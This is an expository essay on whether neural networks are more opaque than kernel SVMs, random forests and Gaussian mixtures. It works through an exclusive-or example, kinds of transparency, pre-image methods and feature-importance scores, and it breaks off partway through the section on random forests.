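# Are neural networks more opaque than other complex models?

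## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes numbers that describe an input, such as the pixel values of an X-ray, and combines and transforms them through layers of simple units to produce a prediction. Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see what happens in between, and people have applied the term to neural networks for decades.

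To call a neural network a black box is to say that it is *opaque*. A person may know all of an opaque model's equations and parameters (the numbers that training has set) and still be unable to follow the model's behaviour or explain it from them. The metaphor is a poor fit if taken literally, because anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that one could in theory print out every step of a prediction. The complaint is that the printout would not help a person understand the model's behaviour.

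People have found neural networks hard to understand for decades. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee using camera images of the road and his own steering as examples. When the vehicle came to a bridge, it swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He found the cause only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. It had relied on roadside grass to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which recounts the episode, attributes the difficulty to the way a network stores information, spread across the strengths of many connections. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) describes a kind of opacity that is intrinsic to certain complex models, "particularly deep learning systems" (networks with many layers),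 and that remains even for experts.

Few people dispute that large neural networks are opaque, but they disagree about whether networks are more opaque than other complex models. Zachary Lipton raised this doubt in 2015 in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay for the data-science site KDnuggets. Networks were often contrasted with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Lipton asked whether logistic regression is still easy to interpret when it has a million inputs, as in genomics, and the evidence for a prediction is spread across all of them. The weights can also be misleading. In a model that predicts diabetes, sugar intake should have a positive weight, but if blood glucose is also an input, the weight shifts to that better predictor, and sugar may end up with little weight or even a negative one. Lipton conceded that networks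 may be harder to understand when there are few inputs.

In *Why do some people hate neural networks/deep learning?*, Raschka considers a neural network no more of a black box than a kernel support vector machine or a random forest, two standard techniques that are rarely called black boxes. He also finds backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, easier to explain than kernel methods. This is a practitioner's opinion, offered in passing and without evidence, and it conflates how easily a teacher can explain a method with how easily anyone can interpret a model the method has produced.

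### One small problem and four kinds of model

A problem with four data points is enough to compare these models. Each input is a pair of numbers, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are positive, and $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are negative. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or" because an input is positive when exactly one of its numbers is 1.

No linear model can reproduce this pattern. Such a model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ and outputs "positive" when the result is above zero. To label $(0,0)$ correctly, $b$ must be zero or less. To label $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ correctly, $w_1+b$ and $w_2+b$ must both be above zero, and so must their sum, $w_1+w_2+2b$. Since $b \le 0$, $w_1+w_2+b$ is at least as large as that sum, so the model wrongly labels $(1,1)$ positive. The pattern also can't be explained one input at a time, because whether $x_1=1$ counts for or against a positive answer depends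 entirely on $x_2$.

Several model families (kinds of model, as distinct from one trained example of a kind) can handle the pattern. A **kernel support vector machine**, or kernel SVM, keeps some of the training points $x_i$, with their labels $y_i$ (written as $+1$ or $-1$) and a weight $\alpha_i$ for each, and decides by the sign of

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity, so the formula is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the stored ones. It works because using a suitable kernel is equivalent to mapping every input from *input space*, where a person can say what a point means, into another space, called *feature space*, and drawing a flat boundary there. In the exclusive-or example, adding a third coordinate, the product $x_1x_2$, is enough. The rule "$x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ is greater than one half" is then linear in the three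 coordinates and classifies all four points correctly. Mapping back to input space is harder, since a point in feature space need not correspond to any input (the pre-image problem).

A **random forest** is a collection of decision trees. A single tree is a set of nested if-then tests, and Søgaard happens to use one that is the exclusive-or pattern under other names: red cylinders and blue boxes belong to class 1, red boxes and blue cylinders to class 0, and the tree checks the colour and then the shape. The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, describes in Breiman (2001) how to grow 50 or 100 such trees, each on a perturbed version of the data and with a random choice of which inputs a test may use. With $T_j(x)$ equal to 1 or 0 according to the answer of tree $j$, the forest of $B$ trees computes

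$$f(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}T_j(x),$$

and the prediction is positive if more than half of the trees agree on it.

A **Gaussian mixture** describes where the data lie. It builds a probability density out of bell-shaped components, each with a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\Sigma_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of the total:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

To use a mixture model as a classifier, one fits a separate mixture for each class $c$ and picks the class for which the density at $x$ times the class's frequency is highest. For the exclusive-or example, two narrow bell curves per class are enough, one over each of the class's points.

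A **neural network** with one hidden layer, the simplest kind that can solve the problem, has the form

$$f(x)=v\cdot\sigma(Wx+c)+d.$$

The network uses the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ to turn the inputs into several weighted sums, applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each, and combines the results using the weights $v$ and the constant $d$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units are enough here, with weights set by hand: $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.5)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$, followed by $f=4h_1-12h_2-1$.

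| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The pair $(h_1,h_2)$ is also a feature space, and the last step is linear in it, as in the SVM. But whoever builds an SVM normally picks the kernel in advance, while a network's feature space is shaped by training.

The *gradient* of a model at a given input is the list of rates at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. At $(0,1)$ the gradient of the little network is $(4,4)$, so raising either input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.04. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input, and computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Programmers use it during training to find out how to adjust the parameters, but the same calculation works on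 the inputs.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

People who call a system opaque may be complaining about different things. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises an influential 2016 article in which Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the technical illiteracy of people who do not write code, and the way machine-learning algorithms operate at scale. She separated them because each needs a different remedy.

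Opacity from secrecy doesn't depend on the type of model. If a bank refuses to publish its lending model, a six-line decision tree is as opaque to the applicant as a neural network. Opacity from illiteracy depends on the reader. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a system can be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to users who lack the capacities to interrogate it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) generalises the point, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, and treats all opacity as relative to a person and what that person knows. Raschka's remark about which method is easier to explain also concerns this kind of opacity, since the answer will vary with whether the listener has studied calculus or the geometry of inner products. Only opacity from complexity and scale could make neural networks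 inherently more opaque than forests or SVMs.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word "interpretable" for several ideas that do not always go together, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

The strictest sense is *simulatability*: a person must be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The exclusive-or network easily meets this standard because a person can work through its nine parameters with pencil and paper. A kernel SVM with 5,000 stored points does not, because each prediction requires computing 5,000 similarities. Lipton noted that the standard could apply to either the size of a model or the length of a single prediction. A decision tree twenty levels deep can have over a million end points, too many to survey, but any one input passes through at most twenty tests.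 He concluded that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable in this sense, and that an unwieldy tree could be less transparent than a compact network.

*Decomposability* means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a node in a tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A forest is more decomposable than a network because each of its tests is understandable, even when the combined vote of a hundred trees is not. A kernel SVM is in between, because each term refers to a stored case that one can look up, but the term's weight has no everyday meaning. The hidden units of the exclusive-or network do have plain meanings ($h_1$ is above zero when at least one input is 1, and $h_2$ only when both are), but that is because it was easy to choose weights that would give them those meanings. Lipton warned against trusting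 such meanings too far even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age, infancy and immune deficiency are also inputs.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, and training an SVM cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Deep networks have no such guarantees. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct minima, each giving a different picture of the data but with about the same error on new cases. Networks are therefore more opaque than kernel SVMs in their training, but which is worse on simulatability depends on the sizes of the two models. Other models can also give unstable results. The usual fitting procedure for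 a Gaussian mixture can reach different solutions from different starting points, and Breiman found that removing two or three per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same accuracy.

Lipton contrasted all three kinds of transparency with *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate procedure, applied after training, explains a prediction. The explanation might be a sentence in plain language, a picture of which pixels mattered, or a similar past case. It may be useful without describing how the model works, so even a model that fails every test of transparency can have its predictions explained this way. People regularly give one another such explanations without access to the workings of their own brains. Gradients can also serve as post-hoc explanations. The KDnuggets essay noted that linear models and networks are both differentiable from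 end to end, so one can see which inputs would change the output most, though for a network the answer holds only near the input in question.

### Søgaard's search for the source

These distinctions classify the complaints but don't explain what about a network causes them. To address that question, Søgaard first divides opacity by what one is trying to explain. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters arose from the training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms.

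Other writers had blamed five properties of neural networks for their opacity. Søgaard tests each property on its own by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is readable, such as a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes classifier (which weighs each input's evidence separately, as probabilities), and considering whether the result is still readable.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
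|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | graded values in place of discrete symbols | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | bent decision boundaries | no | no |
| Instrumentality | parameters without a defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | training on small batches, in some order | no | yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

A model can be nonlinear and still easy to understand. No linear model can express exclusive-or, yet a decision tree that computes it is easy to follow. A rectifier is as simple as an income tax that starts above a threshold. Continuity doesn't explain the opacity either, because naive Bayes already works with graded probabilities. On instrumentality, Søgaard compares hidden units to the compound quantities that scientists use comfortably, such as mass, which is volume times density. He also counts small Gaussian mixtures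 as transparent, although their components are hidden variables.

Size can make a model's verdict hard to explain even when the origin of each parameter is clear. In naive Bayes, each parameter is a simple count over the data, and the model treats every word separately. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is an acceptable explanation of the verdict. As the review gets longer, so does the explanation, until it no longer fits in anyone's short-term memory. Incremental training has the opposite effect, because it can obscure the origin of the parameters even in a small model. A network with two parameters is easy to run by hand, but thousands of examples may have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded.

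If Søgaard is right, nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. The philosopher Boge disagrees, having argued in 2022 that only deep networks are opaque about *what* they have learned. Søgaard replies that people commonly say the same of kernel SVMs and of stacked ensembles, which combine several models. He answers the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five properties together by arguing that some networks lack one or more of them, and that forests trained on a stream of data can also be large, instrumental and incremental.

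One weakness of the argument is that Søgaard relies on his own judgement, and on what the literature usually calls transparent, to decide when a modified model has become unreadable. He did not test whether readers could understand the models. And whenever a critic proposes a harder case, such as a long chain of rectifiers or a hidden variable that mixes hundreds of inputs, he attributes the difficulty to size. He may well be right, but this makes his thesis hard to refute. He presents it as a bold empirical hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, and says he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

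The thesis is also compatible with a weaker version of the popular claim. Søgaard grants that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. If the neural networks in use are much larger than the forests and SVMs in use, they will be harder to follow in practice because of their size.

### How networks came to the bottom of the rankings

Rankings of model families by interpretability are older than most of these distinctions, and neural networks did not always rank last. In 2001, Breiman gave model families letter grades, and decision trees got an A+ for interpretability. To show why, he described projecting a large tree, grown from court records, to a roomful of Colorado judges. One split singled out District N for slow trials, and he heard a judge say "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet" as they left.

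He gave trees only a B for prediction and forests an A+. On a letter-recognition task, the forest made errors on 3.4 per cent of the test cases, against 12.4 per cent for a single tree. But he gave forests an F for interpretability, because he considered it a Herculean task to work out how a hundred trees had arrived at a majority. He also cited neural networks as more accurate but less interpretable than linear regression. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

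Six years later, Kotsiantis compared the main families of models in a widely used review. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019), he described decision trees, rule learners and naive Bayes as naturally easy to interpret, and rated neural networks, SVMs and nearest-neighbour methods very poor on interpretability. The paper contrasts this with Lipton's objection that no family is interpretable by nature, and supports the view that designers have to work for interpretability.

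Charts in the following decade set deep networks apart from other models. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe it as an effort to create systems whose decisions users can understand and appropriately trust. A chart in the programme's industry day slides, available online (DARPA, 2025), plots model families by prediction accuracy and explainability. The chart places deep learning at the accurate and least explainable end, decision trees at the opposite end, and SVMs and random forests between them. It made a persuasive case for funding research, but it reported no measurements, and its explainability axis is labelled "notional".

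Surveys have often drawn coarser distinctions. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) list tree ensembles, SVMs and multi-layer networks as opaque, and their comparison table marks all three "not applicable" for each of Lipton's kinds of transparency. They allow that a forest of a few trees might still count as transparent and that a very simple network might be simulatable. The only difference they record between the three is that networks have an extra entry, for visualisation, in the post-hoc column. They warn that the table is an intuitive picture without experiments behind it. When Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) asked end users, the trade-off between performance and explainability proved much less gradual than such rankings assume.

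## Why do complex non-linear models resist being translated back into their inputs?

A linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, is easy to display because its weight vector $w$ has one entry for each input. If the inputs are pixels, $w$ is an image too, and if they are patient measurements, $w$ is a list with one number beside each measurement. Raising input $j$ by one unit changes the output by $w_j$, whatever the values of the other inputs. A single display of $w$ therefore describes the model's behaviour on every possible input.

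A model can be non-linear and still keep much of this convenience. Suppose the output is a sum of curves, one per input: $f(x)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$. A reader now needs a curve for each input where a single number used to do, but neither curve changes when the other input does. The real difficulty starts when inputs interact, as they do in the exclusive-or example. For any sum of curves,

$$f(0,1)+f(1,0)=f(0,0)+f(1,1),$$

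because both sides add up the same four curve values. The pattern requires the left side to be above zero and the right side to be zero or less, so no sum of curves can reproduce it. Any model that gets all four points right must let the effect of $x_1$ depend on $x_2$. It follows that $x_1$ has no single weight, and that no single vector in input space can stand for the whole model.

This argument applies to kernel SVMs, random forests, Gaussian mixtures and neural networks. It is important in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers on scans and want to get a map of the brain from them. Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2018) write that plotting the weights is a typical approach for linear classifiers but is not feasible for kernel models or deep networks.

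### Linear weights can mislead too

The picture of a linear model's weights is exact, but people often misread it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine a surgeon who consults such a picture before deciding where to cut. In their simplest example, one sensor records the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1=s+d$, and a second records only the disturbance, $x_2=d$. The best linear model is $x_1-x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

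An irrelevant channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The second channel has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but the optimal classifier gives it twice the weight of the first channel to cancel noise in the first. This raises the correlation between the output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

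For linear models, this can be remedied by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. The result, which Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, shows which channels contain the signal. In the two-channel example, this correctly turns the weights $(1,2)$ into a multiple of $(1,0)$. They also ran 100 simulations of 64 channels with a known signal. The raw weights of a logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights, a common adjustment to such models, raised this to 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the penalty, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99.

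The raw weights in these examples correctly describe how the model uses each channel. They mislead only readers who want to know where in the brain the signal is, which is a question about the data. With a non-linear model, both how the model uses each channel and where the signal is remain open questions. Haufe and colleagues write that non-linear models pose the same difficulties of interpretation, and they expect an exact conversion formula only in very special cases.

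### The kernel SVM on four points

The general argument can be stated precisely for a kernel SVM, because the whole model is one sum over its stored points, $f(x)=b+\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)$. If the kernel $K$ is the ordinary inner product, the stored points combine into a single weight vector, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$, and the SVM is as easy to display as any other linear model. Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, consider SVMs especially hard to interpret when the kernel is non-linear.

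The most common non-linear choice is the Gaussian kernel, here $K(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$. On the exclusive-or example, each point has similarity 1 to itself, $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ to the two points that differ from it in one coordinate, and $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ to the opposite corner. An SVM that must classify every training point correctly looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and scales $f$ to equal $+1$ or $-1$ at the training points nearest to that boundary. These points are the support vectors, the ones it stores. By symmetry all four points are equally near, so all four are support vectors with the same weight $\alpha$, and $b=0$. The condition at $(0,1)$ is then

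$$\alpha\,(1+e^{-2}-2e^{-1})=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\approx 2.503.$$

The gradient of this model is

$$\nabla f(x)=-2\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)\,(x-x_i).$$

Each positive support vector adds an arrow pointing towards itself, and each negative one adds an arrow pointing away. At $(0,1)$, the point's own arrow is zero. The other positive point contributes $(0.68,-0.68)$, and the negative points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ contribute $(0,1.84)$ and $(-1.84,0)$. The total is about $(-1.16,1.16)$.

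| Input | $f$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | +1 | $(-1.16,\,+1.16)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | +1 | $(+1.16,\,-1.16)$ |
| $(0,0)$ | −1 | $(+1.16,\,+1.16)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | −1 | $(-1.16,\,-1.16)$ |

A small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output at $(0,1)$ and raises it at $(1,0)$, although both points are positive. Each gradient is a perfectly good vector in input space, and one could display it as a picture, but it holds only around its own point. Averaging them does not help either. The mean of the four is $(0,0)$, which would suggest that neither input matters. (Brain-imaging researchers have built "sensitivity maps" for SVMs that combine gradients in less self-defeating ways.)

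In this tiny case, algebra can rescue the reader. The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per coordinate, and the four terms combine into

$$f(x)=-2.503\;g(x_1)\,g(x_2),\qquad g(t)=e^{-t^2}-e^{-(t-1)^2}.$$

Since $g$ is positive below one half and negative above it, the model gives a positive answer when exactly one of the two inputs exceeds one half. This rule completely translates the model into input space, but it describes the two inputs jointly, and it exists only because the sum over four symmetrically placed points with equal weights happens to factorise. An SVM trained on real data has hundreds or thousands of terms with unequal weights, and generally has no such short translation.

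### Points with no way back

An SVM is linear in feature space, so it has a single weight vector there, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,\varphi(x_i)$, where $\varphi$ maps inputs to feature space. Displaying $w$ as an input would require a *pre-image* of $w$, meaning an input that $\varphi$ maps to it, but most points in feature space have no pre-image.

The feature space from the exclusive-or example, with coordinates $(x_1,x_2,x_1x_2)$, shows why. The two positive inputs map to $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, and the average of these is $(0.5,0.5,0)$. No input maps to this average, because when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0.5, the third coordinate must be 0.25. No input maps to the average for the negative class, $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$, either. The two averages differ only in the third coordinate, which for any input is determined by the first two.

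The Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but the kernel is enough to compute lengths in it. The squared length of $\varphi(x)$ is $K(x,x)=1$ for every input, so all images lie on a sphere of radius 1. The average of the images of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ has squared length

$$\tfrac14\,(1+1+2e^{-2})\approx 0.57.$$

It lies inside the sphere, where no image can be.

Even after rescaling, the SVM's weight vector $w$ is not the image of any input. We can regard each point of this feature space as a function on input space. The image of an input $z$ is a single bell-shaped bump centred on $z$, while $w$ is the function $f$ itself (since $b=0$), which equals $+1$ at $(0,1)$ and $-1$ at $(0,0)$. A multiple of one bump has the same sign everywhere, so it cannot equal $w$. More generally, Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues point out in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces*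 that the feature space contains every weighted sum of bumps, but only single bumps have pre-images. Honeine and Richard (2011), in *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning*, apply this to trained models, noting that the solution a kernel method finds is a sum of bumps with different centres, which is never a single bump.

Neural networks have the same problem. In the exclusive-or network with two hidden units, every input with $x_1+x_2=1$ maps to the same point, $(0.5,0)$, and no input maps to $(0,0.5)$. The French ANR research project *Taming the Beast of the Preimage in Machine Learning for Structured Data* treats kernel machines and deep networks together because both transform the data non-linearly before processing it further. Inverting a network's layers is a separate research topic.

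### Approximate pre-images and what they lose

The usual remedy is to use the input whose image is closest to the target. Schölkopf, Mika and colleagues (1999), in *Input space versus feature space in kernel-based methods*, studied exact and approximate pre-images to shorten the sum that an SVM has to compute and to remove noise from data.

Mika and colleagues tried the second use on handwritten digits. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and kernel PCA does the same in feature space. They mapped a noisy digit into feature space, kept only its components along the main directions, and looked for an image $z$ whose own $\varphi(z)$ was nearest to the result. If the target is $\sum_i\gamma_i\varphi(x_i)$, the best $z$ for a Gaussian kernel satisfies

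$$z=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_i\,K(z,x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i \gamma_i\,K(z,x_i)}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted combination of the training points, but the weights depend on the unknown $z$. So the method starts with a guess for $z$, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until $z$ stops changing.

On the exclusive-or example, the target can be the average image of the positive class. Starting from $(0,1)$, the first step leads to $(0.12,0.88)$, and later steps approach $(0.5,0.5)$. Using the average image of the negative class as the target also leads to $(0.5,0.5)$. The two averages therefore have the same best translation, an input on which the SVM's output is exactly zero. Yet the SVM's weight vector in this example is the difference between those averages, multiplied by about five. (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola describe a simpler classifier that uses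 the difference of averages directly, and observe that its weight vector usually differs from the SVM's. Here the symmetry makes them parallel.)

Applying the method to the weight vector works no better. The denominator is now $f(z)$, so at $(0.5,0.5)$ the formula divides zero by zero. From $(0,1)$ the iteration settles at about $(-0.27,1.27)$, and from $(1,0)$ at the mirror image, $(1.27,-0.27)$. These two answers are equally good, and both lie outside the square formed by the data. Even with the best rescaling, the image of either one accounts for only about 18 per cent of the squared length of $w$. From $(0,0)$ the iteration settles at $(-0.27,-0.27)$, where $f$ is at its minimum, so this is one of the two worst answers available. Mika and colleagues knew the method was unstable when the denominator is small, and recommended restarting from another guess.

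The method removed noise from digits better than ordinary PCA did, by a factor of 1.6 on one kind of noise and 1.2 on another, measured by mean squared distance from the originals. But when the task was to reproduce clean digits exactly, ordinary PCA did better once it used more than about ten components. The kernel version turned one handwritten three into what the paper called "a more prototypical 'three'". Part of this loss of detail was deliberate, because it came from dropping components. A typical three is a good result when the goal is to remove noise, but it is a poor guide to what the model encoded about that particular three.

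Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, found the pre-image without iteration. They measured the target's distances from the images of nearby training points in feature space, converted these to distances in input space, and used them to locate the pre-image, much as a satellite receiver finds its position. This gave cleaner digits than the earlier method, and it also worked with a polynomial kernel, for which their version of the iteration never converged. But if no exact pre-image exists, the distances may be inconsistent. For the average of the two positive exclusive-or points, the conversion puts the pre-image 0.49 from each, but the two points are 1.41 apart, so no point fits both distances. The best compromise is again $(0.5,0.5)$. Kwok and Tsang also used their method to display the centres of clusters found in feature space, and warned that such pre-images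 may fall outside the distribution of the data.

Later methods mostly improved speed and stability. In a comparison by Honeine and Richard on handwritten digits, the iterative method took up to an hour and gave unsuitable results, the distance method took five minutes, and a method that preserves inner products took 1.5 seconds and gave the best pictures. Another approach, used in the popular software library scikit-learn, is to train a second model to map points in feature space back to inputs, with the training data as examples. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, tested that approach on two nested circles of points and found that it sent points from one circle onto the other. A reconstruction that can change which group a point belongs to is risky to use as an explanation.

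N'konzi and Klus proposed a formula that needs neither iteration nor a second model. It essentially replaces every $\varphi(x_i)$ in a sum with $x_i$ and keeps the coefficients, so that $\sum_i\gamma_i\varphi(x_i)$ becomes $\sum_i\gamma_i x_i$. They proved that this returns the exact pre-image whenever one exists, and bounded its distance from the best approximation when none does. It is the most principled of these methods, and it also makes it easiest to see what is lost. Applied to an SVM's weight vector, it gives $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$, which is the formula for the weights of a linear SVM. In the exclusive-or example, the four points cancel and the result is $(0,0)$, because the formula keeps only the part of the model that is linear in the inputs, and this model has no such part.

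These methods are still useful because kernel PCA needs only a plausible input near the target, and practitioners still rely on them. *Curveball Steering* (2026) applies kernel PCA to the internal activity of language models to change their behaviour, and then has to map the result from the kernel's feature space back to the model's own. It describes exact solutions as "generally intractable" and uses approximations. Explaining a classifier is more demanding, because the classifier may rely on the interactions that are lost in translating it back into its inputs.

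### What the support vectors offer

A kernel SVM has one advantage over a neural network, whose parameters contain no list of training examples. The SVM's support vectors are training examples, so they are already in input space, and any prediction can be split into their contributions. At $(0,1)$, the stored point $(0,1)$ contributes $+2.50$, the other positive point $+0.34$, and each of the two negative points $-0.92$, for a total of $+1$. If the stored points were patients, a doctor could pull the records of those with the largest contributions and judge whether the comparison made sense.

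How much this helps depends first on how many cases contribute to the prediction. With a narrow kernel, similarity falls off quickly, so a few close neighbours may account for nearly all of the prediction. With a wide kernel, thousands of support vectors may each contribute a little, with positive and negative contributions largely cancelling, so that no short list of cases explains the sum. This is the same difficulty Søgaard found in long film reviews.

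Noisy data make the list of stored cases longer, because an SVM stores every training point that lies on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. When the classes overlap, a large share of the training set can end up as support vectors. Even without noise, the model in the exclusive-or example stores all of its data. The stored cases also tend to be borderline, so a person who browses them gets a poor idea of what a typical member of each class looks like.

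The Gaussian kernel compares two examples by adding up the squared differences between their inputs and converting the total into one similarity score. A radiologist could learn from it that a new X-ray has a similarity of 0.8 to a stored one, but not whether the resemblance lies in the lungs, the ribs or the exposure of the film.

One can shorten the list artificially. In *Fast approximation of support vector kernel expansions*, Schölkopf, Knirsch and colleagues (1998) replaced long sums with shorter ones, mainly to reduce the computation needed for predictions. Kwok and Tsang point out that methods for finding pre-images can do this, because they can construct a few new points to replace many old ones. The shorter sum is easier to inspect, but the constructed points need not be real cases, so a doctor may find no patient record that corresponds to them.

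## Are random forests and Gaussian mixtures easier to read?

Only half of the argument about kernel SVMs applies to random forests and Gaussian mixtures. An SVM's weight vector lies in a feature space, and usually no input corresponds to it. A forest instead consists of tests like "$x_1>0.5$" that refer directly to the inputs, and the centre of each component of a Gaussian mixture is a point in input space. The other half, about interactions, still applies because any model that solves exclusive-or must treat its two inputs jointly, and a model can also be unreadable as a whole even when its parts are readable.

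### From one tree to a hundred

A single tree solves the exclusive-or example by testing whether $x_1$ is above one half and then, in both branches, whether $x_2$ is. Each of its four leaves (end points) gives a rule, such as "if $x_1$ is above one half and $x_2$ is not, answer positive". Each rule describes a box in input space, and together the four rules translate the model completely.

A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. If every path in a tree has ten tests, the tree has 1,024 leaves, and a hundred such trees contain 102,400 rules, one for each leaf. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a prediction combines 100 rules and up to 1,000 tests, and no single rule decides the outcome. A doctor who wants to know how the forest's predictions differ for older patients may find thousands of rules that mention age, with different thresholds and alongside different tests.

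Listing the rules behind one prediction can still help. In *Looking inside machine learning black boxes*, the programmer Julia Evans describes working with forests of tens of megabytes. A colleague built a tool that printed, for one prediction, the conditions the input had met in each tree and the probability that tree had assigned. In her made-up example about flight delays, one tree gives any flight after 7 a.m. with fewer than 30 passengers a 98 per cent chance of being late, which is implausible enough to suggest a fault in the training data. Evans found the tool surprisingly useful for debugging, though it explained only one prediction at a time.

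The short tree for exclusive-or is also hard to find. The usual algorithm grows a tree greedily, choosing at each step the test that best separates the classes. Splitting first on either $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves half the cases positive on both sides, so neither split looks useful. According to *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023), the greedy algorithm therefore makes its first split at random and only then finds the right second split.

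When many inputs are irrelevant, a random first split will probably use one of them. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved that the number of training cases greedy trees and forests need then grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the best-fitting tree, if one could compute it, the number would grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They also cite a 2024 proof that a two-layer neural network can learn exclusive-or from a number of cases roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

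*Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect in simulations where two of six inputs mattered only through their product. With 500 cases, an ordinary forest had a mean squared error of 0.518, against 0.151 for a variant that can split on two inputs at once. Even with a million cases, the ordinary forest did worse than the variant did with 5,000. Someone who finds few useful splits on those two inputs in an ordinary forest is right about the forest, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that the inputs matter little in the data.

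### What importance scores leave out

Most users of random forests never read the rules and look instead at importance scores, which give one number per input. Impurity importance is based on the criterion used to choose splits when growing the trees. In a group where a share $p$ of cases is positive, the Gini impurity is $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two cases drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different classes. An input's score is the total reduction in impurity from all splits on that input, with each split weighted by the number of cases it affects. Permutation importance measures how much the accuracy of the whole forest drops when an input's values are shuffled among the cases, which breaks the input's link with the outcome.

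In the exclusive-or tree, the impurity is 0.5 at the start and still 0.5 after the split on $x_1$. The splits on $x_2$ then reduce it to zero. So $x_1$ gets a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, although the output depends on both inputs in the same way. In a forest where half the trees split on $x_2$ first, each input's average score is 0.25.

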